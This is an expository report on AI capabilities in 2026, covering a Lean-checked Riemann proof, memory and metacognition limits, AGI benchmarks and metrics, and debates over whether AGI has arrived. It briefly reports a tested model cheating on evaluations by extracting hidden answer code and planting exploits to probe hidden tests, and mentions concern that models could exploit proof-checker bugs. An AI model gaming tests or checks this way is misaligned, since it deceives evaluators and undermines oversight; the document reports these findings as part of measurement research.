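Lean reduces a proof to tiny logical steps and passes each to a small program called the kernel, which accepts or rejects it. Because the kernel could have a bug, users also export the finished proof and run it through checkers written by other people, which are unlikely to share that bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in the checkers, and that some users worried a model asked for a proof might exploit one to get a false proof accepted. Breitner, a Lean developer, has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

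The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day of Alpöge's release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted every step.

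A system that only retrieved and rearranged known arguments would be very unlikely to produce 17 million lines of new deduction without an error. It is also hard to argue that the models just solved famous problems that happened to be easy. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, more often than any other problem.

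The evidence about what machines can do unaided comes mainly from OpenAI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what a first-rate mathematician and a model can do together.

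### What mathematics leaves untested

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest human mental endeavour. That may be right about mathematics, but mathematics is unusual because a program can check its answers.

A checker helps a machine in two ways. During training, developers can give a model the same problem many times and reinforce only the attempts that pass. During use, a system can discard failed attempts before anyone sees them. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts looks infallible if Lean rejects the other 999. The proofs therefore show what a model's best attempt can achieve, not how often an ordinary attempt is right. The surveyors' office manager gets only one attempt at a letter to an angry client, and no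 program can check it.

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This would cover much of programming and engineering, but not obviously judgments about whom to trust, whether to settle a dispute or what a client really wants, because those judgments are tested late, if at all, and people can dispute the test.

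Mathematicians also start with all their premises stated. In an office, the hard part is often guessing which facts are relevant and which are missing, which calls for abduction more than deduction. Even in mathematics, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about a result that OpenAI had announced on the equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof accompanying the result did not correspond to the written proof, so Lean had checked a different argument from the one given to readers.

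Explanation was a clear weakness. Moshkovitz described the Unique Games paper as so badly written, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout, that nobody could read it without AI help. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real aim, human understanding. A machine can now produce a proof without giving people that understanding. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and Alpöge released none of them.

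There is evidence on the other side. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them. The best understood is a readable proof that the equations for an ideal fluid can break down in a finite time, and the least understood is the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Moshkovitz got a clear summary of one part of the Unique Games paper by asking GPT-6 Astra.

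Models can also find faults in ordinary written arguments. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. No formal checker was available for that text, so the skill extends some way beyond Lean.

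### Memory after training

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights when they release the model. The model can still learn from its context, the text it is given, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. If surveyors explain their pricing rules early in a conversation, the model can apply them later in that conversation, but its weights do not change. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that for many current systems, learning still occurred only during training or within the context.

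Hendrycks and colleagues go further. Their tests of long-term memory storage include linking a name to a person met yesterday, recalling the ending of a draft novel from an earlier session, repeating an address word for word, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part. But GPT-5 got full marks for textual working memory, so it could manipulate a list in front of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia, because the model has to learn its situation afresh in every interaction.

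Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover a weakness, which can make a system look more general than it is. One contortion is to keep everything in a very long context. In the standard design, a model compares each chunk of text with every earlier chunk, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Twenty working days of office correspondence needs about 400 times as many comparisons as one day. The model also has to find the one relevant sentence in a month of messages. The researchers think this approach fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

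Retrieval is another awkward workaround. Software stores documents in a database, searches it when a question comes in, and adds the closest matches to the context. This works well when the question resembles the stored text, but badly when the connection is indirect. A search for "book the van for Tuesday" may not find a three-week-old message in which a surveyor mentioned that her driving licence would expire on Monday.

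A system can also write down what it has learned and read the notes when it next starts work. This can help a great deal, as it did when Astra prepared for its robot tasks. But the notes contain only what the system chose to record, and it has to choose before it knows what it will need later.

Calling these methods contortions may be unfair, since people also rely on diaries, filing cabinets and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system together with its built-in tools. They admit the odd consequence that a person would count as more intelligent when holding a calculator. Their approach seems better for judging what a machine could do in the world, because relying on notes does not make a rival less formidable if the notes are perfect. The objection by Hendrycks and colleagues then becomes the practical claim that the substitutes fail on long jobs, which experiments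 can test.

Substitutes for memory, such as a notebook, are likely to work better for facts than for skills. Some people with amnesia show the opposite pattern, improving from day to day at tasks such as tracing a shape in a mirror without remembering that they practised. A language model with a notebook can look up when it last did a task, but reading about a skill is a poor replacement for having it. Small programs partly fill the gap because they store procedures that the system can run again. They suit fixed routines such as reconciling bank statements, but help much less with knowing how to handle a nervous client.

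The more direct remedy is to let a model go on changing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter. This leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. A system could update A and B every night from the day's experience.

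Two problems make it hard to deploy a model that keeps learning. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even if engineers completely solved that problem, a model that kept changing would no longer be the model that passed its safety tests. Each customer's copy would change differently, and a dishonest customer could deliberately train a copy to behave badly.

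Hendrycks and colleagues counted continual learning among the barriers that made a perfect score on their measure unlikely within a year. In Astra's robot experiments of 2026, the improvement came from notes, programs and retries while the weights stayed fixed. In the office-software tests of mid-2026, agents forgot constraints even in the middle of a single task.

The mathematical results do little to change this picture, because a poor memory is less of a handicap in mathematics. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, anyone can build on it without remembering why it is true. Alpöge's timeline runs from early October to 16 November, and throughout such a project the growing library of checked results can serve as a permanent, reliable memory. A surveyor's office has no equivalent, because much of what its manager needs to know was never written down, and some of the written records are out of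 date.

### Knowing one's own limits

For Burnell and colleagues, monitoring one's own thinking includes noticing errors and judging where information came from. It also includes calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right.

In March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were public, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. The evidence for these abilities is therefore much thinner than for mathematics.

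GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements, in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. A typical question is about the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign, which never happened. A system with good metacognition would detect that it has no memory of such a campaign. Search tools reduce these errors, but a system has to detect that it might be wrong before it will look something up.

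Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and dismissed any estimate above 0.5 per cent as "badly miscalibrated", but the proof arrived. Claude later said its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a sign that something might already have happened. It had also, in effect, underestimated what its own family of models could do. Human forecasters did badly too, as the public forecast still pointed to 2035 a week earlier. One forecast cannot establish how well calibrated a system is, but if one adviser gives an event a chance of 0.05 per cent and another gives it 5 per cent, its occurrence favours the second adviser by a hundred to one.

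Metacognition also means acting on one's doubts, which software agents often failed to do in the office-software tests. They could do far better in mathematics without better metacognition, because Lean detects their errors.

The assessment of GPT-5 also shows why a single score for executive functions would mislead. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, which includes tasks such as fitting three cities, their flight connections and a meeting with a friend into a fortnight. It got no marks for adaptation, which is tested with a card game. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice is right. The examiner changes the rule without warning, and the player has to notice and drop the old one. Office rules change in a similar way, but workers usually wait longer to hear that a choice was wrong.

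### Understanding other people

GPT-4 scored zero for theory of mind and GPT-5 scored full marks. In one sample question, Mary picks up a tin of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and carries it to the till. The question is whether she knows the crisps are mouldy. She does not, because she cannot see inside the tin. Answering correctly requires keeping her beliefs separate from the facts of the story.

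Success on such questions shows a real ability, but it is only part of what people do. The question contains every relevant fact and makes it clear that Mary's knowledge is the issue. In ordinary life nobody asks the question, so the system has to notice for itself that a client's cheerful email makes sense only if he hasn't heard about the delay. The models that brought a toddler a knife in simulation similarly failed to notice what mattered without being told.

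People also reveal their feelings through their faces, voices and posture. Burnell and colleagues treat reading these signals as a separate ability, social perception, and a written test does not measure it. Beliefs also change over time, which makes them harder to track. An office manager has to remember who was in the room on the 6th to know what each of five colleagues believes on the 20th. A system could answer every question about Mary correctly and still reveal a secret because it had lost track of who knew it.

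### A month in the office

The surveyors' month uses these faculties in ways that are easy to overlook while they all work:

| Faculty | Where the month needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Working out whether cash will cover wages before a big client pays | The wages bounce |
| Learning | Picking up the firm's pricing from the owner's corrections | The owner corrects the same quotation every week |
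| Working memory | Juggling five people's constraints while booking the van | Two surveyors turn up for one van |
| Long-term memory | Keeping a promise made three weeks ago | The client hears a different story each time |
| Metacognition | Seeing that an overseas job raises an unfamiliar tax question | A confident, wrong tax return |
| Executive functions | Dropping routine work to meet a changed deadline | Tidy files and a missed tender |
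| Theory of mind | Realising that a client has not heard about a delay | An invoice that reads as an insult |
| Social skills | Getting a late payer to pay without losing him | Unpaid bills or fewer clients |

Suppose the system has every faculty in the table except long-term memory. On the 2nd, the owner of a company tells it that a school, the company's largest client, cannot pay until its grant arrives on the 25th, and that nobody should chase the payment. On the 16th, the school's bill is marked overdue in the accounts. Company policy is to send a firm reminder after two weeks, so the system writes one that is clear and correctly addressed. The head teacher, who thought she had an agreement, gives the next contract to another company. The system reasoned correctly from the information it had, but better reasoning would not have prevented the mistake because it no longer had the owner's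 instruction.

A notebook could have prevented this, but on the 2nd the system would have had to see that a passing remark would matter later, which takes some understanding of how the school would feel about a reminder. On the 16th, it would have had to suspect that there was something to look up, which takes metacognition. A person often does both without effort, because the school's name brings the conversation to mind. The usefulness of notes is therefore limited by the other faculties a system uses to decide when to write and read them.

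The notes also have to be very reliable. If 60 of the month's decisions depend on something from an earlier week, and the notes supply it 95 per cent of the time, the system gets about three decisions wrong. Two might be trivial, such as ordering the wrong coffee, but the third might lose the school. Human office managers forget things too, but their colleagues usually know what they tend to forget and remind them. The surveyors could check the system's letters against their own memories, but this would take some of the time they had hoped to save.

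On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a system with full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, but they warn that it would still have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total, because the total alone would conceal this weakness.

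## How the gap between narrow skill and general cognition is measured

An office manager with no long-term memory can score 90 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale because the scale is a plain average. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a system that reaches 100 counts as AGI. The points for two of OpenAI's models add up as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
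| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. The total score doesn't show this, because a model with 5 or 6 points in every domain would score about the same and behave very differently.

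The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that domain than one that can do school calculus. The scale is deliberately capped because it measures only how far a system falls short of the human level.

These results are from 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The measure is a list of tasks for people to try out by hand, so nobody can run it automatically on each new model.

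### Averages that penalise a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a strong domain make up for a missing one. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as fractions of full marks, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores drag the result down more, and for very negative p only the lowest score matters. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean. This is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. For GPT-5 it is

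(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

because a single zero wipes out the product.

Fourati avoids this collapse by replacing any zero with a millionth. The geometric mean of the scores above is then about 15 per cent. (Fourati gets 16, from an earlier version of the scores that added up to 58.) That figure depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of a millionth. A thousandth would give 31 per cent and a billionth would give 8, though no memory test could distinguish these three levels of ability.

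Fourati's main measure, a coherence score, is steadier. It averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1:

C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7. Leaving the zero as it is would lower GPT-5's result by less than two points.

The case for a strict average is that mental abilities depend on one another, so the weakest one limits the rest. This is convincing for memory, as the surveyors found when their system sent the school a reminder, but less so for hearing, which a text-only program doesn't need. The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small improvements. If GPT-5 had 3 points for memory storage, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

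As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 per cent is fairly close to the score of about 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But the two scales have different units, and the near match could easily be luck.

Tests designed for humans may reveal less about a machine than about a person, whichever way the scores are averaged. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a few short tests reveal a lot about a person. For example, someone who can explain a difficult clause in a contract will almost certainly notice if the last page is missing. The same inference may fail for a machine, which learned in a different way. Examiners therefore have to check many abilities in a machine that they can take for granted in a person.

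### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues propose a method that produces no overall score. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties on the researchers' list. They keep the tasks secret to avoid contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in format because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

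A large sample of people, the human baseline, then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, since many real-world tasks need abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and through education.

Finally, the testers work out what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 people take the attention tests and the system beats 620 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile for attention. The system's profile consists of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, according to Burnell and colleagues, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

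Most of the sample would fail a standard that requires beating the median for all ten faculties. A person has an even chance of beating the median for any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it for all ten. They are related, so the true share would be larger, but still a minority. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be a better all-rounder than most people.

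The choice of people to compare the model with matters just as much. The same model might beat most adults at algebra but hardly any engineers, so a company can make its model look better by picking a weak baseline, and a sceptic can make it look worse by picking specialists.

The method has not yet produced results for real systems. The March 2026 paper illustrates it with three invented profiles, and the team was still building secret tests with academic researchers.

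Google DeepMind's older grid, Levels of AGI, combines breadth and performance into a single label. "Competent" for a general system is the label closest to what most people have meant by AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, no public system had reached this level on the evidence of 2024 and 2025. Placing a newer model on the grid would require agreement about which tasks to include, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

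### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can perform well after enormous amounts of practice. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize accordingly counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can learn, and just as efficiently.

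ARC-AGI-3, the third test in ARC Prize's series, puts the player into a simple turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because it excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is more demanding than a typical person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A score near 100 per cent is therefore well above ordinary human performance, even though ARC Prize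 describes every game as solvable by people.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and treats every company's models alike. The model can write notes to carry forward, but the harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, the model also lost access to the oldest part of a long game. The alternative harness keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

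OpenAI found that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The effect was larger still for Astra at the "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the alternative.

The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness suits a comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move earlier, and most people would play badly without that memory. OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent in its launch announcement.

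With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. To guard against contamination, it tests on games that are not public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same practice for the earlier tests in the series. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can learn something new from little experience.

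However, it is evidence about a narrow kind of novelty, because the games always respond to an action in the same way and each has a definite goal. A surveyor can't count on either from a new client. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Measuring ability in hours

A score of 62.7 per cent has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures models' ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

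The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* how METR calculated horizons from 228 software tasks. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task between them, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tried the tasks repeatedly, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took.

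METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂ t

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's general ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When P is one half, the log-odds of success are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.7. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.7 to the left side. A one-hour task is three halvings shorter than 8 hours, which gives 2.1, or an 89 per cent chance of success. A 64-hour task is three doublings longer, which gives −2.1, or 11 per cent. An 80 per cent chance requires a left side of about 1.4, which takes two halvings, to two hours. An employer who needs four out of five jobs done properly would therefore need to limit this model to jobs of about two hours or less, despite its 8-hour horizon.

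GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. One reason the interval was so wide is that the newest models could already do most of the tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised the collection in January. That left few tasks hard enough to measure the models' limits.

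METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

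The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between different people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR's averages of human times include only successful attempts, and counting the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

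Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

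Some models also cheat on tests, which makes their ability harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it planted exploits in its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them all as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating.

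The largest doubt concerns which kinds of task are tested. Large automatic tests can only use tasks that a program can mark, so they leave out work where success is a matter of judgment. METR's November update included some of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

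Figures from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder than benchmarks. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes data on how its researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model.

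In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these figures with benchmark predictions. At 80 per cent success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's best models, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

These numbers make the comparison look more precise than it is. Naam inferred the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make any worker look bad.

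Even so, OpenAI's two results together show that task length explains much less of its agents' failure than it does in the worked example above. In that example, a model's success rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent when its tasks became four times shorter. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of tasks lasting around three hours, but needed tasks about fifteen times shorter to reach 80 per cent. An agent can also fail a short task because it is bad at that kind of task or because nobody told it something it needed to know.

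### Paid work

The most direct way to find out whether a machine can do people's jobs is to give it some of their work. Burnell and colleagues consider such tests a necessary complement to cognitive tests. A trial in a real office shows whether a system fails, and a cognitive profile helps explain why.

Two well-known tests of AI on paid work appeared in 2025, with very different results. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Mazeika and colleagues, uses whole freelance projects, such as producing an animated video. A project counts as a success only if a reasonable client would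 accept the result, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them.

Both figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the contrast between them still matters. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and a clear request for a particular document. A freelance project, such as a video, has many parts, and a client will reject all of it if the sound is missing.

More recently, in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One research organisation's work is a small and probably demanding sample of the economy, but it is the sort of desk work at which language models should do best.

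Like other totals, the Index can hide differences between subjects. Lee split the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The first GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167, so a firm choosing a model for programming by the overall score would have picked the weaker one.

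### The dispute of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

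OpenAI could have used either of two definitions of AGI. The one in its Charter concerns economically valuable work, and nobody had shown that Astra met it. The other describes AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this meant, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

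Brockman cited as evidence Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3. The computer scientist Toby Walsh replied that the games in ARC-AGI-3 measure only one part of general intelligence, and that there must be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Walsh's definition of AGI was much stricter, requiring it to match every human cognitive ability. The robot that built a tower of blocks in one attempt out of fifty seems to support him, but only if the definition includes physical skill.

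The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, assessed Astra against many tests proposed over the decades, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. For some of the tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found it, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

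The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He preferred a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, in a post reproduced in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

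Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, but several of the ten tasks seem closer to superintelligence. The criticism of the tasks is fair. Hardly any human could do eight of them, so failing the list cannot show that a machine is less general than a person. But switching definitions did not overturn a finding that Astra was AGI, because Astra had no published score on the older definition either.

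Some people thought machines had passed the threshold long before Astra. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They took general intelligence to mean broad competence at roughly the human level, and rejected demands for perfection or mastery of every task, since no person could meet them. This is a reasonable account of what people mean when they call each other intelligent, but it leaves out gaps that matter to an employer. A person who cannot remember last week may be highly intelligent and still be unable to run an office.

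Each position in the dispute goes with a different meaning of the term:

| What AGI means | Who used it | How Astra stood |
|---|---|---|
| Left undefined | Huang, and largely Brockman | No evidence could count against the claim |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | Not shown |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize | Ahead of people in simple games, untested on most other skills |
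| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score |
| Succeeds at eight of ten set tasks | Marcus and Brundage | None done at its release, as far as Marcus knew |
| Matches every human cognitive ability | Walsh | Very unlikely, in his view |
| Broadly competent at about the human level | Chen and colleagues | Already true of earlier models |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under the ten-domain score, the Levels of AGI grid and the ARC tests of learning.

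Astra's results weaken one of those three verdicts, because a machine has now learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. They help much less in deciding whether machines meet the economic definition, for which the study found insufficient evidence either way. Deciding that would require records of firms giving most of their paid work to machines and getting better results, and benchmarks cannot provide those records.

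## The argument that machines cannot match human cognition

Tests that measure the distance to human cognition assume that a machine could cover it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no machine ever will. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their argument has five steps:

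1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human system in software.
4. A machine that equals human intelligence is therefore impossible.
5. Machines will therefore never rule the world.

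The publisher's summary gives only the first two steps as reasons, but the conclusion also requires the claim about emulation. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes that claim from the book's opening pages. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument, applied it to large language models and added a chapter on the limits of physics.

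### Complex systems and adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict almost exactly from equations and fixed rules. Pendulum clocks and computers are logic systems, while the weather is a complex system. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the book's seven marks of complexity, most of which are easy to see in the weather. Its ingredients change, as when a volcano adds ash to the air. They play different roles, and several physical forces act on them at once. The Sun keeps supplying energy, so the air never settles down. No fixed line divides the weather from its surroundings, such as the oceans. The weather is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

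The remaining mark, non-ergodicity, carries most of the mathematical weight. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. Across a large crowd of players, the average growth factor is

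(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

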